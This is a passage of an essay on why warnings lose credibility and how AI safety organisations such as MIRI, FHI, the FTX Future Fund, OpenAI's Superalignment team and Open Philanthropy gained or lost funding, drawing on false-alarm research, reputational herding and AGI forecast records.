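| Nothing for 15 years, then 20% a year | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Vague and distant warnings lose the least credibility when nothing happens, because they rule out the least. After ten quiet years, a backer who correctly adjusts for this will trust the person who said "some day" more than the person who said "probably this decade".

A precise warning should gain more credibility than a vague one if the evidence does arrive. Suppose that even when a warner is wrong, there is a 1 percent chance a year of an accident that looks like what they warned about. If one happens in the first year, belief in a warner who predicted a 20 percent chance a year rises from 50 to 95 percent, while belief in one who predicted 1 percent stays at 50. But someone who gave a precise warning has to keep their funding until then, so a long period without accidents favours people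 who never made a claim that could be proved wrong.

Many warnings about AI also depend on how capable the systems become. If someone warns that AI will be dangerous once it can outplan people, ten years without such a system are evidence about AI timelines but very little evidence about the danger. A funder who counts only the years will lose too much confidence in the person who gave the warning.

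### Tornadoes, icy roads and a dam

Weather services issue enough warnings for researchers to study how people respond to false alarms. The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the stated period. By that measure, 74 percent of its tornado warnings over five years were false, according to *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015).

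Most of the older research they reviewed, on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes, found that false alarms did not make people ignore later warnings. Some newer findings differ. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American regions with different rates of false alarms. Trainor and colleagues report that this research found a high rate raises the likelihood of deaths and injuries by 29 to 40 percent. Casualties are only indirect evidence, though, because they don't show whether the victims had ignored a warning.

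Within a month of a tornado warning, Trainor and colleagues asked people what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, but they did not believe that false alarms were more common where they lived. Nobody tells the public when a warning has turned out to be false. People also disagreed about what "false alarm" meant.

Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes a 2019 survey of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States, who were very bad at estimating how often tornado warnings were false alarms. Residents of places with many false alarms sought shelter at some of the highest rates in the survey. Tornadoes that strike without warning may matter too. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) linked both false alarms and missed tornadoes to people's trust in the weather service, and linked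 that trust to how people said they would respond to future warnings.

The effect is easier to find in laboratories. In the 1980s the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with painful shocks and then cancelled them, and each cancellation made the next threat less credible. More recently, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had participants decide whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that people followed the advice less when 38 of 56 recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 29 of 45 were. The effect was moderate, but the false alarm rates differed only slightly, at 68 and 64 percent, so participants may have been reacting more to the nine extra false alarms than to the rate. LeClerc and Joslyn also found that people followed the advice more and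 made better decisions when the forecast included the probability of freezing.

A 2023 online experiment, also described by Nautilus, compared the effects of false alarms and missed warnings over ten simulated seasons. Participants who often received false alarms spent less on protection, while those whose forecasts often missed bad seasons spent more, even when a safe season was forecast.

People can stop trusting an alarm that has never been right. In July 2020, a crew accidentally set off a siren in Carnation, Washington, a town of about 2,000 people, warning that the dam upstream had failed. Residents fled or sat in traffic expecting to drown. Seven more false alarms followed over four years. The mayor told Nautilus that when he drove to the evacuation site, nobody else came. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether the alarm was real, though she knew that waiting was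 probably a mistake. But the director of the town's senior centre said the false alarms had left her staff better prepared.

Carnation is only one town, but its situation is closer to that of AI than Tornado Alley's is. People in Oklahoma know that some warnings come true, because they have seen the damage. Nobody has seen a dam fail at Carnation or an AI system cause a global catastrophe, so people have no warning that came true to weigh against those that haven't.

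### Credit for preparing

Voters give little credit for preparation even when disasters are common and the preparation works. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in about 3,100 American counties between 1988 and 2004. Relief spending, which mostly pays people for damage already done, won votes for the president's party. An increase from $1 to $10 per person in a county raised the party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending, such as on flood protection and firefighter training, had no detectable effect on votes.

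They estimated that a dollar of preparedness spending prevented $7.37 of damage within a single four-year election cycle. Counting later years, and allowing for interest and wear, the dollar was worth about $15. The standard error implies a range from about $1.60 to $13 for the single cycle, so preparedness probably saved more than it cost, though perhaps not by much. The estimate is also an average, so if the government had already chosen the most urgent projects, the next dollar would have done less good. In the 2004 cycle the government spent about five cents on preparedness for each dollar of relief.

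Healy and Malhotra found that voters did not reward preparedness projects that started and finished within one presidential term, or especially large ones. So neither the delay of benefits until a later presidency nor the small size of projects seems to fully explain why voters ignore preparedness. The explanation they examined most closely was that relief usually goes to individuals as a payment, while everyone shares the benefits of preparedness. Another possibility, which they could not test, is that people never see the damage that preparedness prevents.

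Later work gives more reason for hope about voters. *Preparation versus relief* (WashU, 2021) describes a study in which Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino traced opposition to preparedness spending to missing or mistaken information about its advantages. They found that having lived through a disaster made little difference. The 2035 Initiative argues in a brief, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. These findings can be reconciled with Healy and Malhotra's, since people may favour preparedness when surveyed but forget it when they vote. AI safety donors are in a better position than voters because they chose the cause and can ask for information.

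### Why it is safer to be wrong in company

How much a mistake harms a warner also depends on whether their colleagues agreed with them. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) explains why managers who care about their reputations might copy one another and ignore what they privately know.

In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to make an investment. Each is either able or not, and neither knows which. Able managers receive informative signals, which tend to agree because they reflect the same truth. The others receive noise. Investors see both decisions, learn how the investment turned out, and revise their opinion of each manager.

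The effect on the second manager can be illustrated with the simplified version of the model in Moreno de Barreda's slides, *Reputational Herding* (2011), where two able managers always see the same signal. Suppose that half of all managers are able, that an able manager's signal is right 80 percent of the time, and that the investment is as likely to be good as bad. The first manager declines to invest, but the second has seen a favourable signal. The two signals cancel out, so the odds are still even. If investors take each decision at face value, they will estimate the chance that the second manager is able as follows.

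| Second manager's decision | If the investment was good | If it was bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline, like the first manager | 46% | 65% | 56% |
| Invest, against the first manager | 53% | 13% | 33% |

The estimated chance that a manager is able falls from 50 to 13 percent if the manager is wrong alone, but only to 46 percent if both managers are wrong. Being right alone helps little, because two able managers would never disagree, so a disagreement counts against both. The second manager therefore declines to invest regardless of the signal, and the decision gives no information to investors who understand this or to anyone else.

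In a comment on the model, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that managers can copy each other even when able managers don't tend to make the same mistakes, as long as one outcome already looks more likely than the other. The second manager then expects the popular view to prove correct, and voices it in order to look able. An AI researcher in 2008 who had private doubts about safety was in much the same position. Most colleagues thought a loss of control very unlikely, so the researcher's safest course was to agree.

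Studies of stock analysts suggest that departing from the consensus can harm a career, mostly for people without a track record. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for bold forecasts, even when the forecasts were equally accurate. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik) found that among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus had better careers. During the stock market mania of the late 1990s, analysts' careers depended more on optimism and less on accuracy. Stockbrokers have a commercial reason to favor optimists. Charitable donors lack that reason, though a donor whose wealth is in AI shares might have a similar one.

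### Rajan at Jackson Hole

In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, presented *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* at the Federal Reserve's summer conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The meeting honoured Alan Greenspan, who was about to retire as chairman. Rajan argued that bankers and fund managers had strong incentives to take risks that paid a little in most years and lost a great deal in rare ones. He said they also had reason to take the same risks as their peers, to avoid doing worse than them. If those risks went bad together, he warned, banks might stop lending to each other.

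Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the paper's premise "slightly Luddite" and "largely misguided". In his book *Fault Lines* (2010), Rajan recalled feeling "like an early Christian who had wandered into a convention of half-starved lions". Lending between banks seized up in August 2007, and Lehman Brothers failed thirteen months later.

The audience turned on Rajan before he had been wrong about anything. Even if his warning had implied a 5 percent chance of a crisis each year, the two quiet years that followed should have lowered a neutral listener's belief in it only from 50 to 47 percent. His reception is therefore much better evidence of how people treat unwelcome warnings than of how they treat false alarms. It also did him little lasting harm. He had a professorship at the University of Chicago to return to, and in 2013 he became governor of India's central bank.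 Those harmed by the warning's failure to persuade were mostly people who lost homes and jobs in the crisis. A junior economist who said the same thing in 2005 might have fared worse, but Jackson Hole offers no such case because no junior economist was invited.

### When experts change their minds about AI

Early warnings about AI met a similar reception for a similar reason: they sounded odd, even before enough time had passed to prove them wrong. According to henryaj, Dylan Matthews now says he dismissed the danger in 2015 partly because the idea was weird. Most weird claims are false, so doubting them is a useful shortcut for someone with no time to study them. The shortcut works badly for new technology, where true predictions can also sound weird.

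The most important convert was Hinton, who left Google in May 2023 and warned publicly about AI. He had previously thought that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away. Eliezer Yudkowsky had been making related arguments for about two decades, but newspapers treated the warning as news when it came from Hinton. He was 75 and had a Turing Award, the kind of record that protects a forecaster's reputation when he makes a bold prediction. Later that month, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A joint statement removes much of the risk in Scharfstein and Stein's model, because any signer who turns out to be wrong shares the error with the others.

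When researchers come to believe that AI is dangerous, critics can use their earlier forecasts against them. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, computers would read scans better than people. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and Hinton has admitted the mistake. In *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong*, a column on the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) uses the mistake to argue against "doomerism" about AI in general. The inference is weak, because a forecast about jobs in one profession can fail while a warning about loss of control is sound. But it has some force, because Hinton expected a technical ability to change the world faster than it did, and some warnings about danger also assume that such changes will come quickly.

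### Dates that moved

By late 2025, several prominent forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, had moved later. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, listed several examples. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress published that April, "was actually AI 2028" and had become "AI 2029". The forecast on the prediction site Metaculus had moved from 2030 to 2033 within the year. The post compared these changes to Elon Musk's prediction, repeated every year for about seven years, that self-driving Teslas were roughly a year away, and raised the question of when a reasonable adjustment becomes a repeated mistake.

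The updating example gives part of an answer. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving each year. Their median date for its arrival is then about three years away. If AGI hasn't arrived a year later and they haven't changed their estimate, the median date is again about three years away. A forecaster can therefore move the date back by one year every year without changing their mind, even though listeners should be losing confidence in the 20 percent. Metaculus's date moved back by three years in one year, which the passing of time alone can't explain, so its forecasters had come to expect slower progress.

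The title of *AI 2027* caused part of its trouble. It named the single year the writers thought most likely for AGI, which in this kind of forecast is earlier than the year by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving. Readers remembered the title. The date attracted attention that a probability distribution would not have, but the writers lost credibility when they changed it.

One commenter on the post agreed that short timelines would somewhat damage effective altruists' credibility, but argued that a 10 percent chance of AGI was more than enough to justify the work. That is a reason to keep funding it, consistent with the table above, where a belief can fall to 10 percent and still matter if the stakes are high enough. Another commenter objected that the money could have gone to nuclear disarmament, and that if AGI might come much later, a small chance of it this decade does not settle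 how much to spend now.

Some sceptics did not claim that the slow patch proved them right. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that readers who had moved towards their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed might not have understood that view. They argue about how AI will spread through society over the medium term, so one model's release was never much of a test of their argument.

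### Nearly everyone was too slow

Within a year, the mood of late 2025 looked mistaken. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, reviewed 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concluded that the general public and superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly. Progress they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

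| What forecasters predicted | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI can complete 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
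| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd had given the last of these a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted such progress in mathematics in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Todd also cites an estimate that events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, which makes that scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. At that speed, something it placed two years after publication would arrive three to ten months late.

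Todd is not a neutral judge, and he chose which forecasts to include. Most of the misses also happened for the same reason, which is that progress continued on the faster trend that began in 2024, so they are closer to one large error than five separate ones. On other questions, forecasters did well. Most expected AI to have little effect on economic output or employment by now, and so far they have been right. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

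The researchers who gave the median date of 2054 were wrong by almost three decades, but they shared the error, and few if any of their careers seem to have suffered for it. *AI 2027* was off by much less and drew much more ridicule. A funder who judges forecasters by how much they were ridiculed will wrongly conclude that *AI 2027* was the less accurate forecast.

### Right about capabilities, right about danger

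None of the predictions Todd scored was about harm. Someone who warned in 2010 that AI could destroy humanity was claiming at least that AI would become extremely capable and that people would then fail to control it. Suppose a sceptic in 2015 gave the first claim a 10 percent chance within 20 years, and the second a 10 percent chance if the first came true. The sceptic would then have put the danger at 1 percent. Raising the first number to 80 percent because of recent progress would raise that estimate to 8 percent, which may justify far more funding. But test scores have not changed the second number, and someone who had started with 50 percent for it would now put the danger at 40 percent.

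People who accept that the early warners were right about capabilities still dispute how well they understood the danger. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that researchers at MIRI had expected it to be very hard to give a machine a usable picture of what people value, and that GPT-4 had shown this to be easier than they thought. Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was getting it to care about them. Both sides were reading the same old essays, which did not set out what each view predicted for a system like GPT-4. If they had, the argument would have been shorter, and the warners might have had a clear success to point to.

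A safety funder therefore has reason to trust early warners somewhat more about what AI will be able to do. How far that trust should extend to their views on control depends on whether they reached both sets of views by the same reasoning. A person who foresaw rapid progress by extrapolating trends in computing power has not necessarily shown skill at judging whether AI can be controlled.

### False prophets and lucky ones

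Some repeated warnings are wrong. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines in that decade killed far fewer, and world food production grew faster than population. Ehrlich still defended the book's central argument for decades. A supporter could have said in 1980 that he was early, and again in 1990, the year he won a MacArthur fellowship. So failed warnings do not always ruin the people who give them. Ehrlich's secure university post and an audience that shared his worries protected him from the evidence against his prediction about as well as they would have protected him from unfair criticism.

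A warning that comes true can also make a lucky forecaster look insightful. If 100 people with no special insight each warn of a different disaster that has a 5 percent chance of happening within ten years, about five will be right, and journalists will ask them what they saw that others missed. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang found a similar pattern in economists' forecasts from Wall Street Journal surveys (*Predicting the Next Big Thing*, 2010). The forecasters who had correctly predicted the most extreme outcomes had worse records overall, because they often made extreme predictions and most of those were wrong.

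To tell insight from luck, a funder needs forecasts with dates and probabilities that the forecaster wrote down beforehand. Todd could identify his mistakes because he had given numbers to a forecasting panel in 2025. Most people who warned about AI before 2015 left essays that a reader in 2026 can interpret as supporting several different predictions.

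## Case histories of AI safety organisations

If limits to arbitrage explain how AI safety work loses support, the field's history should include groups whose backers saw no results, concluded that the work was bad, and withdrew. Five organisations have left enough of a record to check this: two of the oldest research groups, a charitable fund that lasted nine months, a team inside OpenAI, and the field's largest donor.

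| Organisation | Who supplied the money | Who could stop it | How long the work looked wrong or useless | What ended or saved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, since 2000 | Private donors, later also a large foundation | Its donors and its own leaders | More than a decade for its warnings; many still doubt its mathematics | Its leaders gave up on their main research in 2020, and a few large gifts paid for a new mission |
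| Future of Humanity Institute, 2005–2024 | James Martin, later Open Philanthropy | Oxford's philosophy faculty | About ten years | The faculty froze its hiring, and the university closed it |
| FTX Future Fund, 2022 | Sam Bankman-Fried | Bankman-Fried and his creditors | Too short a time to tell | Its donor's company collapsed in a fraud |
| Superalignment team, 2023–2024 | OpenAI | OpenAI's management | Too short a time to tell | Its leaders resigned, and the company dissolved it |
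| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), AI grants since 2015 | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | The same couple | About seven years | The couple kept paying |

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, at first to speed up the development of human-level AI. In 2005 the institute turned to the danger that such an AI might pose, as Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. A small group of private donors paid for this work, and the investor Peter Thiel became the most important of them.

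For years the institute mostly wrote about the problem and co-hosted a conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to mathematics. Under its Agent Foundations agenda, it studied how an ideal reasoner should think, for example about a mathematical statement that it has not had time to prove. Money still came in small amounts. The institute's director at the time, Soares (2015), reported that 263 donors had given $631,957 in its biggest fundraiser so far. The institute spent $1.65 million that year.

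In 2016 Open Philanthropy evaluated MIRI's research. MIRI submitted five recent results it considered noteworthy. Four AI researchers who advised the foundation reviewed them, with help from eight outside academics, and a foundation staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. One paper impressed its reviewer, but the reviewers found most of the work difficult and unimpressive. Taken together, the results were about what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers also agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

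MIRI had told the foundation before the review that reviewers with so little time would probably be unimpressed, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. If that was true, the foundation was like Shleifer and Vishny's investors, who see the same loss whatever caused it.

The foundation decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and gave $500,000 instead. It still gave some support because it thought its own judgement could be wrong, given how few people were qualified to assess the work. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, was also the most optimistic. But the foundation warned that it would probably stop renewing its support in two or three years unless it saw a stronger case.

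That case came within about a year, largely from one reader. An outstanding machine learning researcher wrote a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for giving probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The method treats probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no trader with a practical strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* gives the review as a main reason for a new grant of $3.75 million over three years, about half of MIRI's budget. Most of the foundation's advisers were still sceptical, but it was willing to pay for what it now considered a real chance of something extremely valuable.

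Open Philanthropy kept increasing its support for MIRI. In 2019 it granted about $2.65 million over two years, and in 2020 it granted roughly $7.7 million and supplied about two thirds of MIRI's income.

#### Losing faith in the research

By then MIRI had moved most of its effort to a programme it began in 2017. MIRI hoped to find a new basis for building AI that people could understand and direct, without relying on the methods behind modern neural networks. From 2018 it kept most of this work secret by default, partly because it feared helping others build powerful AI. Donors therefore had even less to judge it by.

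MIRI's researchers lost confidence in the programme before the donors did. Nate Soares wrote in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong.

Time was part of the reason for stopping. Soares argued that the field was working to a deadline, and that if a project was going too slowly, its members should give it up for something with a real chance of being ready. An arbitrageur who knows the true price can wait as long as the money lasts, but Soares's concern about AI timelines gave him a reason to stop even if funding remained.

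MIRI held no fundraiser that winter because it wanted firmer plans first. Five months later, an anonymous investor gave it cryptocurrency that it sold for $15.6 million, the largest gift in its history, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). The donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of this a year until 2024 and the rest from 2025. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave another $4.4 million. Together the gifts equalled about two and a half years of spending.

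Both donors had also given in 2017, during an earlier cryptocurrency boom. The timing suggests that their gifts depended more on their wealth than on MIRI's latest results. MIRI was prudent to sell the anonymous donor's tokens quickly, because the tokens lost more than four fifths of their value over the next year and a half.

#### From research to public warning

By 2023 MIRI's leaders no longer expected anyone's technical research to succeed in time. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024) explained that the release of ChatGPT had made the public and policymakers more willing to discuss extinction. MIRI would now prioritise policy and communication, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Many readers welcomed this, but one predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical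 research.

The gifts of 2020 and 2021 paid for the change of direction. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, and it held no fundraiser from 2020 to 2024. *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024) reports that it still had just over two years of reserves. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller but cost MIRI far more than it earned.

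MIRI (2025) asked the public for $6 million to extend its runway to two years. It expected to end the year with $10 million, enough for 15 months at its planned annual budget of $8 million. It did not know how many of the donors who had funded its mathematical research would also support its public warnings.

At first, fewer people gave to MIRI's 2025 fundraiser than it had hoped. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker financed mostly by Jaan Tallinn, added $1.6 million. More than half of the donors were new, but returning donors gave 62 percent of the $1.8 million. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Even after 25 years and a bestselling book, MIRI got nearly four times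 as much from these two people as from its public fundraiser. Its reserves roughly tripled and are now enough for about three years.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was short of money for most of its first decade. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford in 2005 with three years of funding from James Martin, who had made his fortune in computing. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) lists FHI's main income up to 2016: £2.5 million from the Oxford school that Martin endowed, £0.9 million from the insurer Amlin, and a little under £1 million from private donors. That comes to about £400,000 a year, excluding academic research grants.

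At first the institute could pay only three researchers besides Bostrom. They had to write papers that other academics would recognise, and they took on less relevant projects to bring in money. A member of the institute complained online that private donors might hold these projects against it, even though it had taken them on because it lacked private money. This is a small example of the problem in Linnainmaa and Moreira's model, where managers waste effort on looking good because their investors may leave.

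Sandberg recalls that many of the institute's subjects "once elicited sneers of derision". That changed after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and the staff grew to about 40.

A large part of the second grant was never spent. The faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring, and in 2020 it barred the institute from raising money or taking on staff. The institute's researchers joked about a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. It had taken that many to get one small grant paid into their account after the funder and the university had both approved it. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

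Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* finds fault with both the institute and the faculty. Former staff believed that the faculty was deliberately holding them back. For example, a donor offered to pay to expand the institute's Covid-19 forecasts, but the expansion never happened because the university could not easily accept the grant. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to work at the institute, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Bostrom spent little time on relations with the faculty, and when Open Philanthropy asked the university to give the institute more autonomy, the request was badly received.

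The faculty valued papers in leading philosophy journals, while FHI valued ideas that might improve the world. The Global Priorities Institute, which studied similar subjects in the same faculty but in a more conventional academic style, stayed open after FHI closed. This suggests that the conflict was not simply about subject matter.

In January 2023 a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public. The university suspended him, and in August it concluded that he did not hold racist views. He told Ough that the university had said it was closing the institute for lack of operational capacity and had denied that the email played a part. The hiring freeze had begun more than two years before the email became public.

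Bostrom told Ough that he wishes he had "pulled the plug" on the institute in 2019 or 2020. Its largest team left the university in 2021 and still exists as the Centre for the Governance of AI, but many of the others stayed because they valued their connection with Oxford. Sandberg concluded that long-term funding with few restrictions is worth more than a large sum. That is good advice for donors, but it would not have saved the institute, which had already received such a grant from its largest donor.

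### The FTX Future Fund

In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started a fund to improve humanity's long-term future. It planned to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. It had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments by June, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute, and Fortune (2022) reported that it had awarded $160 million by 1 September.

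Only part of FTX's funding was for AI. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* cites a New York Times count showing that FTX and its associates had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 organisations working on AI. Of this, $500 million was an investment in Anthropic. The remaining $30 million or so was still several times what the whole AI safety field had spent in 2016.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's staff resigned, saying they could no longer process grants and would probably be unable to honour many of those they had promised. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of taking billions of dollars from customers to cover losses at his hedge fund. A jury convicted him in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

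It is unclear how much of the $160 million never arrived. Some grantees lost instalments they had counted on. Others feared having to return money they had already spent, because a bankrupt company's creditors can sometimes recover its gifts. Effective Ventures, a charity at the centre of effective altruism, agreed to pay back about $27 million. Some people had changed careers because they were relying on a grant. Open Philanthropy gave $753,162 to help individual grantees find other work, and helped some organisations separately.

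The most useful precaution for these grantees would have been a second donor. A lock-up or an endowment would have given them little protection, because those arrangements stop a donor from changing his mind, but much of this money belonged to FTX's customers.

FTX's creditors also had to sell a good investment. They sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, well over twice what FTX had paid. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) puts Anthropic's total value at about $1.5 trillion when it offered shares to the public that year.

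### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI set a goal of working out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, so the team's share of the total would shrink as the company bought more chips. Nobody outside OpenAI could enforce the promise.

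That December, the team published an experiment testing whether a weak model could teach a strong one, since people will have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. The team trained GPT-4 on answers from a model at about the level of the much older GPT-2, including the mistakes, and used a technique that encouraged GPT-4 to be more confident in its own answers. On language tasks, GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-3.5 and far better than the weaker model. The result was encouraging, though the team did not claim to have solved the problem.

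In November 2023 the company's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, with Sutskever's support. Sutskever then changed his mind, and Altman returned within days. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike both resigned. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Former staff and others close to the team told Fortune that the company had repeatedly refused the team's requests and never delivered the 20 percent.

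OpenAI dissolved the team about ten months into its planned four years and moved the remaining members to other groups, saying this would integrate safety work more closely with the rest of its research. That can be a sensible way to organise a company, but it removed the only group to which OpenAI had made a measurable promise.

Leike went to Anthropic to do similar research, and Sutskever founded the company Safe Superintelligence. Both were famous enough to find new backers within months, but a less well-known team might have disappeared.

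### A funder that stayed

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, began funding AI safety in 2015. Nearly all its money came from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. The table lists some of Open Philanthropy's largest early commitments and its grants to MIRI and FHI, by year.

| Year | Commitments |
|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.2 million towards research grants by the Future of Life Institute |
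| 2016 | $5.6 million to a new AI safety centre at Berkeley; $0.5 million to MIRI |
| 2017 | $30 million to OpenAI over three years; $3.75 million to MIRI over three years; £1.6 million to FHI |
| 2018 | £13.3 million to FHI |
| 2019 | $55 million to a centre for technology policy at Georgetown University; $2.65 million to MIRI over two years |
| 2020 | About $7.7 million to MIRI |

Stephen McAleese added up its public grants and estimated that it spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. Jacobin reports that its grants for 2025 came to about $840 million, of which nearly $490 million was for "long-term and existential risk". This category also covers other dangers, such as pandemics, but Jacobin describes it as overwhelmingly AI safety. Benjamin Todd estimated at the end of 2024 that Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety.

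The couple could wait because they had no investors of their own. When they began, most AI researchers still doubted the danger, and it was seven years before the release of ChatGPT led many outsiders to take the subject seriously. The foundation also funded several approaches, so it did not need any one of them to succeed.

A group that Open Philanthropy turned down had few other funders to approach. In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several areas. It had also told its grantmakers that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. One critic estimated that Good Ventures still supplied about 95 percent of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced. An Open Philanthropy staff member disputed this. He said that other donors were willing to fund right-of-centre work, and he thought good proposals were scarcer than money.

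The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for safety laws, closed in 2025 because it could not raise enough money. Its former director complained that the field's main funders had never told him what results they expected. He counted about three researchers for every advocate in American AI governance and thought the ratio should be the other way round. He wanted funders to publish written criteria and score applications against them, as many ordinary foundations do.

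He conceded that such scores would be hard to test, because nobody can observe whether a policy paper made a catastrophe less likely. Written criteria would still let applicants see and dispute what a funder values. They might also make a dominant funder's mistakes more uniform, if every applicant starts writing to the same list. Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million in 2026, which is some evidence against the strongest form of the complaint, since MIRI campaigns bluntly for a halt to AI development.

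### Why the support ended

Fraud ended the Future Fund, a conflict with its host ended FHI, and OpenAI's priorities and internal conflicts ended the Superalignment team. MIRI's researchers abandoned their programme while they still had money. None of the four groups that depended on a backer or host lost its support mainly because outsiders saw no results and concluded that the work was bad.

MIRI came closest to the pattern in 2016, when Open Philanthropy cut a possible $3 million grant to $500,000 after disappointing reviews. But the foundation had examined the work itself, and later increased its support. It behaved like an investor who knows that a poor result is weak evidence. The Center for AI Policy may fit the theory better, but its funders could also have disliked its strategy or thought that other groups did the same job better.

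These cases are a biased sample, because they became well known by attracting large sums. Groups that never found a first donor left no annual reports, and neither did researchers who saw how hard it would be to find funding and chose another subject. FHI's early projects for Amlin and the European Union are a recorded example of the kind of caution that Shleifer and Vishny expected from traders who foresee investors withdrawing their money.

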